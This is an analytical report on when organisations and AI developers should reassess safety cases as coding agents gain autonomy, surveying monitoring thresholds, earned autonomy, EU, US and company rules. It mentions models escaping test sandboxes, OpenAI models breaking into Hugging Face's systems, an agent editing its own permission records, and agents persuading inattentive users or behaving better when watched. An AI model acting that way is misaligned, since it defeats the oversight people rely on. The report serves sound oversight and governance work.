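| Actions per month | 10,000 | Above 15,000 | Above 20,000 |
| Permissions | Source code only | New read access | New write access that version control can't undo |
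| Longest unattended run | None | Any run in a sandbox with no outside connections | Any other run |
| Agents per developer | 1, with about 100 prompts a day | 2 | 3 or more |

If any one of the first three limits in the last column is crossed while the other two quantities stay at their baseline, more harmful actions would get through than the 2 a month the company tolerates. This assumes that unreviewed actions are no riskier than the rest. That may not hold for a saved approval for Python, which can run anything, so the company should treat such an approval as if it removed review altogether.

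Separate thresholds for each input can miss the combined effect of several changes. Suppose the reviewed share falls to 95%, the catch rate falls to 88% and the volume rises to 13,000. None of these changes alone would trigger even a retest, but together they let about 2.1 harmful actions through each month. The company should therefore recalculate this monthly total whenever an input changes, and reassess if it exceeds 2.

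The trigger should track the actual values, which may differ from those in the company's documents. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes security tests in which the prompts told Claude models that they had no internet access. A partner had misconfigured the test environment, and in 3 of 141,006 runs the models reached the internet and accessed live systems at three organisations. Krentsel and colleagues recommend verifying such isolation beforehand and monitoring for violations. The company could have a script try to open the live database from the agent's account every night and raise an alarm if it succeeds.

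The baseline and the alarms also have to be protected from changes by the agent. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, points out that the workflow that produces an agent's actions may also modify the material that people's earlier understanding of the system depended on. For example, a coding agent that can edit its own settings file could change both a permission and the record of it.

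The catch rate is the hardest quantity to monitor, because the company has to plant harmless test commands and count how many its developers refuse. If they refuse 18 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. If they refuse 90 of 100, the range narrows to about 82% to 95%, all of it above the required 80%.

The response depends on how much of the argument the change affects. If the change is small, the company only notes it and updates its total. If it affects one premise, the company retests that premise by collecting fresh evidence, such as the catch rate at a higher workload. If a premise is false or the objective no longer fits, the company has to redo the case. If one mistake could cause a permanent loss before the reassessment is complete, the company suspends the change until then.

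A named person, not the developer who wants the extra access, has to make each of these decisions. That person also needs authority to reduce the agent's access, and Carlucci and colleagues found no such role in AI developers' published frameworks. Software can recommend a decision, but as Dykstra notes, an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation assigns responsibility. If the named person doesn't answer, the old setting should stay in place.

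That default works only for changes that need permission. The company can hold back a database password until somebody decides, but it usually learns that the catch rate has fallen after some harmful commands have run. Where possible, it should therefore turn quantities it only monitors into settings it controls.

### What the proposals would notice

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The issuer could be a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests. If the agent's specifications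 or environment changed, the developer would have to repeat the procedure, though a minor update could go through faster.

Their example of a change that would require renewal is a new tool that can manipulate a database, as in the company's case. But they choose it because the tool creates more situations in which the agent may ask for approval. The company's agent could keep the same certified level with the new tool, even though one missed command could now cost $380,000. A certificate is useful evidence of how often an agent consults people, but the company would still need to assess separately what the agent can damage.

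An expiry date covers changes that nobody noticed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* asks developers to state how long a safety case should hold and why, and which events would end it sooner, such as a model update, a jump in capability or a wider deployment. The reviewers were concerned that Google DeepMind was working to improve some of the abilities that, according to its case, the model lacked. The company has a similar conflict if it plans to give its agent more autonomy, because carrying out the plan would invalidate the case. Its safety case should state which planned step would invalidate it.

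Lee and colleagues propose a pattern for safety arguments about systems that change continually. After each update, the developer argues that the system is still acceptably safe because the update went through a formal change procedure, the new version shows no statistically significant decline on safety tests, and indicators from everyday operation stay within bounds set in advance. The changes they list include retrained models, refreshed data and new tools, but not reduced human review, so the company would have to add its own figures on human review to the indicators.

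A test for a significant decline is also too lenient when the samples are small. If the old version did harm in 2 of 200 test tasks and the new one in 6 of 200, the observed rate has tripled, but the difference could easily be due to chance, so the test would not flag it. For systems compared with a human baseline, Lee and colleagues use a stricter test that requires the developer to show that any worsening stays within a set margin. The company should use that test for its updates too. Their case study, on AI-assisted evaluation of government tenders, applies the stricter pattern, so their pattern for continual updates is still untried.

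Krentsel and colleagues want a versioned argument that links the main claim to its evidence, assumptions, approved scope, owners and the conditions that would invalidate it. Their subject is software that agents write, not agents' permissions, but the structure suits both. Each important assumption that can be observed gets a monitor, and each alert has a response chosen in advance, such as stopping a rollout or returning to the previous version. The monitors can reveal a false assumption before anything visibly goes wrong.

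After an alert, the team would preserve the evidence, work out what has to change, revise it, test again and release gradually. Krentsel and colleagues warn that a monitor derived from the same documents as the software may have the same gaps. If the company's safety case omits a database, a monitor generated from that safety case won't check for one. They therefore want people to review the monitors and add independent measurements.

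### Permissions that shrink by themselves

Somebody still has to respond to an alert, and the agent may keep its access until they do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes software that automatically reduces an agent's authority when the evidence for it lapses. The owner first sets a limit on what the agent may ever do. Within that limit, the software works out which safety claims the current evidence supports and allows only the actions those claims justify. If new evidence arrives, the agent's authority can grow again, but never beyond the owner's limit.

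The software checks separately whether a piece of evidence is valid and whether it applies. In Shajari's example, tests support letting a trading agent act alone under certain market conditions. A severe disruption then puts the market outside those conditions. Neither the agent nor the test results have changed, but the results no longer apply, so the agent may have to trade smaller amounts, get human approval or only make recommendations. Similarly, the company's measurement of its developers' catch rate could be a week old and still not apply to database commands, because it covered only source code.

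Shajari also covers actions that the agent has queued but not yet run. Each permission includes the version number of the agent's authority at that moment. If the authority shrinks before the action runs, the number no longer matches and the gateway rejects the action. For the company, this would stop a database change that the agent scheduled at six in the evening if the agent lost its write access at eight, before the change ran.

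The experiments tested the software in scenarios with one set of trading rules and a simulated broker. They checked, among other things, that it denied actions by default, reduced and restored authority as evidence changed, ignored irrelevant changes and rejected outdated actions. Shajari describes the results as evidence about one implementation in one field, not a guarantee that the approach prevents harmful behaviour. The tests don't measure how many harmful actions the software would stop in real use.

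Returning to human approval is a sensible fallback after a market disruption, but it would be a poor one if evidence showed that developers miss harmful commands. In that case, the agent should lose write access instead.

| Proposal | What leads to a reassessment | What happens | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | A change to the agent's specifications or environment | An outside body tests the agent again | Longer runs; more agents; greater damage at the same level |
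| Review of Google DeepMind's case | An expiry date or a listed event | The developer evaluates the case again | Unlisted changes, until the expiry date |
| Lee and colleagues | An update, or an indicator outside its bounds | The developer compares versions and approves the updated case | Reduced human review, unless an indicator covers it |
| Krentsel and colleagues | A false assumption, or other evidence that weakens confidence | A preset response, then revision and gradual release | Assumptions that nobody wrote down |
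| Shajari | Evidence that expires or no longer applies | Software reduces the agent's authority | Anything the software can't observe, such as developers' attention |

None of these proposals has been shown in everyday use to prevent losses. The company could combine them by setting an expiry date for the whole case, monitoring the premises it can measure, and automatically limiting the most dangerous permissions.

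### Four changes to the coding agent

Suppose developers save approvals for routine commands until 7% of the agent's actions skip review. About 1.6 harmful actions a month get through, which is within the limit, but the reviewed share has fallen below 95%, so the company retests. It checks what each saved rule can reach and plants test commands among the remaining prompts, and the security lead then decides which rules to delete. If the team asks to switch to auto mode, the company has to redo the argument about oversight, because a classifier would replace the developers as reviewers. The new argument might succeed, since the classifier's 17% miss rate would keep the company just within its limit. The team keeps manual approval until the security lead accepts the argument.

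A request for write access to the live database calls for suspension, so the company withholds the password. The company has to restate its limit in terms of money or lost records before anyone can judge the request. If the developer needs access only to investigate a slow query, a read-only account may be enough. The company would then retest by trying to write and delete with that account and checking where the agent could send what it reads.

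Next, the developers want to extend the agent's supervised ten-minute runs to unattended ten-hour runs, with a classifier checking commands. This crosses the threshold for redoing the safety case, because no developer would be approving actions overnight. While the company redoes the case, it could allow shorter runs. If the classifier misses 17% of harmful actions and its errors are independent, a run of about 300 actions has a 5% chance of at least one uncaught harmful action. The company could set the harness to stop the agent after 300 actions, with all work committed beforehand and no outside connections. A limit on actions is better than a limit on hours, because a faster agent does more in the same time.

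A developer asks to run twenty agents instead of one, which would produce about 2,000 prompts a day. Answering them would take nine hours at the median time Hossain and colleagues measured for a conventional prompt. The company puts the request on hold and allows two agents while it measures the catch rate at that workload. A good result with two agents doesn't justify twenty, so the company would have to measure again before each large increase. It also has to consider that twenty copies of the same model may make the same mistake on the same day.

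### Earned autonomy

These responses mostly restrict an agent. Under earned autonomy, an organisation may instead relax approvals once an agent has performed well, much as an employer supervises a new employee less after a trial period. This is reasonable if the agent's record is long enough and collected well enough to support the decision.

A standard result called the rule of three gives the length. If each action does harm with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean actions in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time. Solving e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/n.

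After 300 clean actions, the company can be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below 1%, which at 10,000 actions a month still allows up to 100 harmful actions. The company's agent, which attempts a harmful action 1 time in 1,000, would pass a 300-action trial 74% of the time. To show that it could remove all review and stay within 2 harmful actions a month, the company would need about 15,000 clean actions in a row. If failures cluster in bad runs, it should count runs instead of actions. Thirty clean nightly runs show only that fewer than about one in ten goes wrong.

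No practical record is long enough to show that the most severe harms are sufficiently unlikely. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* says that systems capable of severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, that would take about three billion trials without a failure.

A long record can also mislead if the company collected it while developers were reviewing the agent's commands. Counting only losses would give the agent credit for mistakes the developers caught, so the company has to count refused commands as failures too. Even then, the record doesn't show what the agent would have done next if the developers had allowed those commands.

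Approval prompts also let developers correct the agent. When a developer refuses a command and explains why, the agent understands the task better, and its later actions improve. Without the prompts, it would continue with its original misunderstanding. Developers may also choose safer tasks while they are supervising closely, then assign harder ones once they trust the agent.

People may pay less attention as an agent's record improves. If a developer stops reading carefully after a month without problems, the next month's record will look cleaner because the developer notices fewer mistakes. Feng and colleagues ask how a misaligned agent might exploit this by gradually persuading disengaged users to approve risky actions. Under earned autonomy, those approvals would count in the agent's favour. A model that can tell when people are reviewing its work might also behave better during the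 trial than after it.

A better trial reproduces the conditions the agent will work under afterwards. Krentsel and colleagues recommend releasing software in stages, starting with simulation, then a shadow deployment that handles copies of real requests without affecting users, then release to a small group and finally to everyone. The company could let the agent work without prompts on a copy of the database for a month and have reviewers examine everything it did. This would show what the agent does when nobody corrects it, though the copy would have to resemble the live system.

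An organisation should also grant earned autonomy separately for each kind of action. Three hundred clean test runs in a sandbox are good enough evidence to stop requiring approval for test runs there, because a 1% failure rate would waste a few minutes now and then. They provide almost no evidence that the agent can safely delete customer records.

The organisation must also be able to withdraw the autonomy. Shajari treats authority as reversible rather than as a measure of an agent's maturity, and doesn't assume that it survives when an agent changes its own prompts, skills or memory. A model update should also restart the count, because the record describes only the system that produced it, unless the organisation can show that the new version does no worse. Agents will therefore take longer to earn autonomy.

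### Sign-off, splitting, hidden settings and delay

Triggers that fire too often would reproduce the problem they are supposed to solve. Suppose the company plants 20 commands a month for each agent and reassesses whenever developers catch fewer than 16. If their true catch rate is 90%, they will still fall below 16 by chance in about 4% of months. Fifty agents would produce about two false alarms a month, and whoever handles them would soon learn to sign them off without investigating.

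Larger samples would help. The company could also wait for two bad months in a row, but that would delay its response to a real decline. Shajari separates changes that might affect an agent's authority from the smaller number that do, so software can recheck the first kind and involve people only in the second. Krentsel and colleagues would leave routine changes to lightweight automated checks and save people's attention for serious or irreversible ones. The company should still test the decision-makers by occasionally submitting an unsafe request.

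People can also split a large increase into small ones, deliberately or not. If ten updates each raise the rate of harm by 5%, every update may pass a comparison with the version before it, but the total increase is 63%. Cumulative thresholds prevent this. The company compares each new version with the last one it fully assessed, and resets the total only when it redoes the safety case. It also has to add up changes across teams, because one team may raise the volume while another removes reviews.

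Agent makers face a harder problem, because users change settings that the makers don't control. Anthropic could count how many Claude Code users had allowed Python to run freely, but the count doesn't show whether a particular user's agent can reach a practice project or a hospital's records. A maker can limit its safety claim to the settings it enforces, and reassess when the share of sessions outside those settings grows. The organisation that runs the agent can do more, because it controls the systems the agent reaches.

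One of Shajari's options is to put the check in the system the agent acts on. If the company's database accepts write commands only with a current authorisation, the agent can't change customer records even if a developer turns off every prompt on their own computer. This doesn't protect files on that computer, and somebody still has to make sure the developer's own database password isn't stored where the agent can use it.

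The last objection is that assessment is too slow. The outside review of Google DeepMind's case took four person-months, and the reviewers leave open whether a faster cycle is possible and whether they would have to join earlier in development. A company that changes its agent every week can't repeat such a review for every change.

The company can shorten the work by assessing a range of settings in advance. If it has tested its agent with up to two agents per developer and unattended runs of up to 300 actions, its teams can change settings within those limits without asking anyone. A change outside the limits would require reassessment, but only of the premises it affects. This requires the company to have recorded which evidence supports which premise.

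Delay matters most when the change goes live before the assessment is complete. If a change raises the number of harmful actions that get through from 1 to 10 a month and the reassessment takes three months, 27 extra harmful actions get through in that time. Dykstra proposes "invalidation latency" as one of two measures for testing whether accountability holds up as a system changes. The company could record how long after each change somebody marks the old evidence as out of date, and how long until somebody restricts the agent. If those delays are long, it is safer to finish the assessment before the change takes effect, although the developers lose some of the agent's help in the meantime.

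## Laws, standards and company policies that require reassessment

The hypothetical company can write reassessment triggers for itself, but not for the firm that makes its agent. Laws, voluntary codes and the vendors' own policies also call for reassessment in some circumstances, and most of them refer to a new model, a more capable model or a new purpose. They are less clear about a pure autonomy increase, in which the model and its task stay the same and people check less. The wording sometimes settles whether reassessment is required, but more often this depends on interpretation, and some of the laws are too new for a court to have interpreted them.

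### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that sort job applications, grade students or judge creditworthiness. Coding agents are not normally high-risk, so these duties don't cover the company's agent. But suppose the company also has an agent that sorts job applications, and a recruiter approves each rejection before the agent sends it. The company then lets the agent send rejections without approval, but doesn't change the model.

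Article 14 is the part of the EU AI Act that comes closest to addressing the human-review premise. It requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, with measures that match "the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". They must be able to override the system, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. The article sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. A provider (the firm that develops the system or sells it under its own name) could warn recruiters about automation bias and arguably comply, even if the recruiters then approved nearly everything.

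Article 14 sets a standard but does not specify when compliance must be reassessed. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, in which the provider demonstrates that the system meets the Act's requirements, "in the event of a substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), a change to a system already on the market is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

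The recruitment agent probably meets this definition. Its purpose is unchanged, but if the provider relied on the recruiter's approval to satisfy Article 14, removing that approval affects compliance. This is an interpretation, because the Act does not mention approval steps here. Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. It also sets a lower bar than the definition by covering any change that "may affect" compliance, but recitals guide interpretation and do not create duties.

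A provider can avoid a new assessment if its first one covered a mode in which the agent sends rejections on its own, because switching to that mode is then not a substantial modification. Article 43(4) makes a similar exception for systems that continue to learn, if the provider described the changes in advance in its technical documentation. These exceptions are sensible when the provider has tested the unsupervised mode, but they also let a provider avoid reassessment by listing every level of autonomy with little evidence for any of them. For recruitment systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so an outside body might not notice.

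The Act gives no numbers for what counts as substantial. *Modification Threshold Framework*, a compliance guide, tells organisations to set their own thresholds and suggests starting points, such as a change of more than 0.03 in AUC-ROC, a standard measure of how well a model separates two groups. Most of its suggestions concern the model's statistics or inputs, which stay the same when a recruiter stops reading rejections. The list also includes a change in "deployment context", which could cover the recruiter's change only if the organisation defines it that way. The company could also set a threshold for the share of rejections that a person reviews.

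The company that uses the system must also follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. It is unsettled whether turning off a prompt in a vendor-supplied menu counts as the customer's modification or the vendor's.

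Article 9 may be more useful for handling gradual change because it requires the provider to keep reviewing and updating its risk management throughout the system's life, whether or not anyone has made a substantial modification.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now begin on December 2, 2027, for uses such as recruitment and on August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. Systems already on the market when the duties begin will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, and what counts as a significant change is also open to interpretation. The Centre on Regulation in Europe's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026)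 examines substantial modification and the division of responsibility between the firms involved.

### The EU's code for general-purpose models

Other parts of the Act already apply to the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). The Code's safety chapter applies to providers of models that pose a systemic risk "and not AI systems", so it might seem not to cover an approval prompt, which belongs to the system around the model.

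The Code's rule on updates is broader, however. A developer must update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the systemic risks has been materially undermined. Examples include a material change in how people use the model or integrate it into other systems. The Code also lists the level of human oversight as a source of systemic risk. A large enough cut in human review can therefore require an update even if the model stays the same, though what counts as "material" is unsettled.

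OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company applies this rule. For example, OpenAI will update a report "if the model's use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". This example is narrower than the Code's. It requires someone to conclude first that the risk has increased, which is often what a reassessment is meant to find out. It also mentions only OpenAI's own systems, so it would not cover a customer connecting the model to a live database, although the general rule might still apply.

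OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it won't consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. If users spent those six months turning off approval prompts and leaving agents to run ten times longer, the scheduled check could result in no update, and only the general rule would still apply.

When OpenAI accepts a risk under its framework, it documents the reasons, along with "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". If the justification relies on people approving an agent's actions, the end of those approvals should be documented as one of those conditions. But the framework deals with severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and the loss of the company's customer records would fall far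 short of that threshold.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A developer that only gives an existing model more autonomy does not modify the model, so the most natural reading is that it does not have to publish a new report.

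California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which must explain how they decide that a model has been modified enough to need a new report. A developer could include a large reduction in human oversight among its criteria, but the law doesn't require this. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Because these summaries follow a schedule, they could cover a gradual increase in autonomy inside the developer even if no one classifies it as a change.

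SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might break this rule if it told the public that people approve certain dangerous actions, then removed those approvals without correcting the statement. This reading is untested, and it would only require the developer to correct the statement, not reassess the risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature amended it to follow California's approach, so it raises the same question of what makes a model "substantially modified". Illinois' SB 315 covers audits. An auditor can catch a developer that ignores its own criteria for reassessment. But if those criteria leave out human oversight, the developer can cut it and still pass the audit.

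### OpenAI's policy before and after the Hugging Face incident

Company frameworks are voluntary, though laws such as SB 53 now require large developers to publish one and follow it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) has the wording that best fits an increase in autonomy. It covers "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes OpenAI's earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". The examples are allowing users to train the model further, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the model), and adding significant new features.

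Whether removing approvals calls for a new assessment depends on what the earlier safeguards report relied on. The framework lists claims that such a report might include about a misaligned model, including that AI and human oversight detects and prevents harm, and that restricted permissions leave the model unable to cause it. If the report relies on either claim, removing the oversight or widening the permissions makes the report inapplicable, and a new assessment should follow. If it relies on the model's lack of ability, the same change may not affect whether the report applies.

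OpenAI could reasonably argue against reassessment for deliberate misuse. It already tests models with the most capable settings and the best tools available, so a new autonomy setting may add nothing to what the tests assumed. That argument doesn't work for safeguards against the model's own mistakes, because those safeguards depend on who is monitoring the model. When it is unclear whether the framework applies, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, decides. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so it would not apply to most changes to an ordinary coding agent.

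Whether a safeguard is required can depend on how the requirement is worded. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts accused OpenAI of leaving out required safeguards against misalignment when GPT-5.3-Codex became its first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that these safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it said the model had not demonstrated.

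The framework uses that phrase in its description of the risk. The neighbouring column, which lists the safeguards, requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. The critics' reading is therefore closer to the text, though OpenAI's is possible, since the described risk presumably explains why the safeguards are there. On either reading, long-range autonomy means a model's ability to carry out a long sequence of harmful actions without human direction, regardless of how long users actually let it run.

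In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Fortune reported that they operated independently for days. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered all training and other runs in which models used tools. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring for every reinforcement learning run (training by reward) and every evaluation that involves tools. For GPT-6 Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

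These requirements depend partly on capability and partly on access, so giving tools to a model that had none can now require a safeguard even if the model itself hasn't changed. But the safeguard still relies on people. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff then have up to 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. That is fast for an investigation but far too slow to stop a deletion like the one at PocketOS. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

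OpenAI said it would revise its Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together and to reflect the environments in which models operate. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the plan as a rewrite of the company's safety rules.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. They would therefore not apply when a customer turns off approvals.

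OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it moves to outside customers. OpenAI also says that at each stage it evaluates whether its protections are sufficient for the model's "capabilities and access". "Access" could include wider permissions. But the safety review is tied to a move to the next stage, and an agent that outside customers already use can gain a great deal of autonomy without changing stage.

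OpenAI's latest proposal is again based on capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. The main measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next part of a text. A model's perplexity is the same whether a person approves all of its actions or none. OpenAI does not say who would enforce the thresholds.

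### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment when a model had four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or when six months of improvements in further training and testing methods had accumulated. Both conditions concern what the model can do. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, relies instead on periodic Risk Reports. These are due whether or not anyone notices a change, so they can cover reduced oversight that a capability threshold would miss. But a report may come months after the reduction, and will cover it only if the people writing the report consider oversight relevant.

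Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, requires a review of the safety case before an external launch if the model has reached a critical capability level. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also requires a review before large-scale internal deployment. A big internal rollout can therefore lead to a review even if the model has no new capability. Removing an approval step for a model already in wide internal use doesn't make the rollout larger, so it may not lead to a review under this rule. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case asked for the missing list of events that would end a case early.

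### Guidance for agents, and rules from medicine and the military

Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and access from the start, define when a person must approve an action, and check that human oversight remains effective despite automation bias. The last recommendation concerns the catch rate, which the AI Act doesn't require anyone to measure.

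The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including validated deployment, the ability to interrupt an agent, and human oversight. It concludes that governance mechanisms for agents are only beginning to emerge. It also notes that responsibility is spread across developers, the organisations that use agents, cloud providers and open-source projects. This division makes reassessment harder, because whoever changes a setting often doesn't have the safety argument that the change undermines.

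A maker of medical software normally needs a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker can instead seek approval in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, as long as the device keeps its intended use.

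If software marks suspicious areas on a scan for a radiologist, a plan could cover retraining it on new images. Letting it diagnose without a radiologist would probably change its intended use and so fall outside any plan. This is an interpretation of the rules, but it follows from describing the device by what it does for a clinician. A safety case for an agent could similarly define the product as "an agent whose database commands a developer approves", so that removing the approvals would make it a different product.

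US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". In a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator chooses the targets. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before the department develops or fields them, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Turning a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one can therefore require a senior review even if its sensors and software are otherwise the same.

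The directive also requires testing after changes to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers must look for new operating states and test each one further as appropriate. An agent's "don't ask again" setting is a new operating state in this sense. Similar testing would be excessive for most coding agent settings, but the directive shows that a rule can make review depend on the human's role.

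### Automated approval as the default

The table applies the same question to each rule. "Text" means the rule's wording gives the answer, and "interpretation" means the answer depends on a reading others could dispute.

| Rule | What counts as a change | Who must act | Does a pure autonomy increase qualify? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | The provider, or whoever makes the change | Probably, if compliance relied on human approval | Interpretation; duties not yet in force |
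| EU Code of Practice | Anything that materially undermines the reasons for accepting a systemic risk | Developers that signed the Code | Yes, if it is large enough | Text; "material" is unsettled |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A new or substantially modified model | The model's developer | Probably not, unless the developer's own criteria include it | Interpretation |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A significant change in deployment conditions that makes earlier reports inapplicable | OpenAI | Yes, if those reports relied on oversight or restricted permissions | Interpretation of company policy |
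| OpenAI's reviews between stages | A move from research to internal or external use | OpenAI | No, unless it comes with such a move | Text of company policy |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Mainly the schedule for Risk Reports | Anthropic | It may appear in the next report | Interpretation of company policy |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | A launch, or some large internal deployments, at a critical capability level | Google DeepMind | Probably not | Interpretation of company policy |
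| Singapore's agentic framework | No fixed trigger; continuing checks on oversight | The organisation using the agent | Recommended | Text; voluntary |
| FDA rules on medical software | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an accepted plan covers it | The manufacturer | Probably | Interpretation |
| Directive 3000.09 | Changes after initial testing, or a weapon that no longer needs an operator to select targets | The Department of Defense | Yes | Text |

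When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, an AI classifier replaced the developer as the usual reviewer of commands, but the model stayed the same. The AI Act's high-risk rules were not in force, and they would not have applied anyway because a coding agent isn't normally a high-risk system. SB 53 probably didn't require a new report, since Anthropic did not modify a model. A manufacturer that made the same change to a hospital's diagnostic software would probably have needed the regulator's agreement first.

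Of the rules in force, the Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed, is the most likely to require a reassessment. A new default that affects a large share of users is plausibly a material change in how they use the model. But the Code requires an update only if the change undermines the reasons for accepting a systemic risk. In Anthropic's own experiment, the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did. On that evidence, the new default reduces risk on average, and Anthropic could reasonably conclude that no update is required.

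That conclusion may be right for Anthropic but wrong for customers with careful reviewers, because their loss of protection would not appear in the vendor's average. Rules based on the vendor's estimate of overall risk can therefore miss the places where human review was working.

Anthropic carried out an assessment before it switched the default. But the switch made the hypothetical company's premise about developer approval false, and none of these rules clearly required Anthropic or the company to reopen the safety case.
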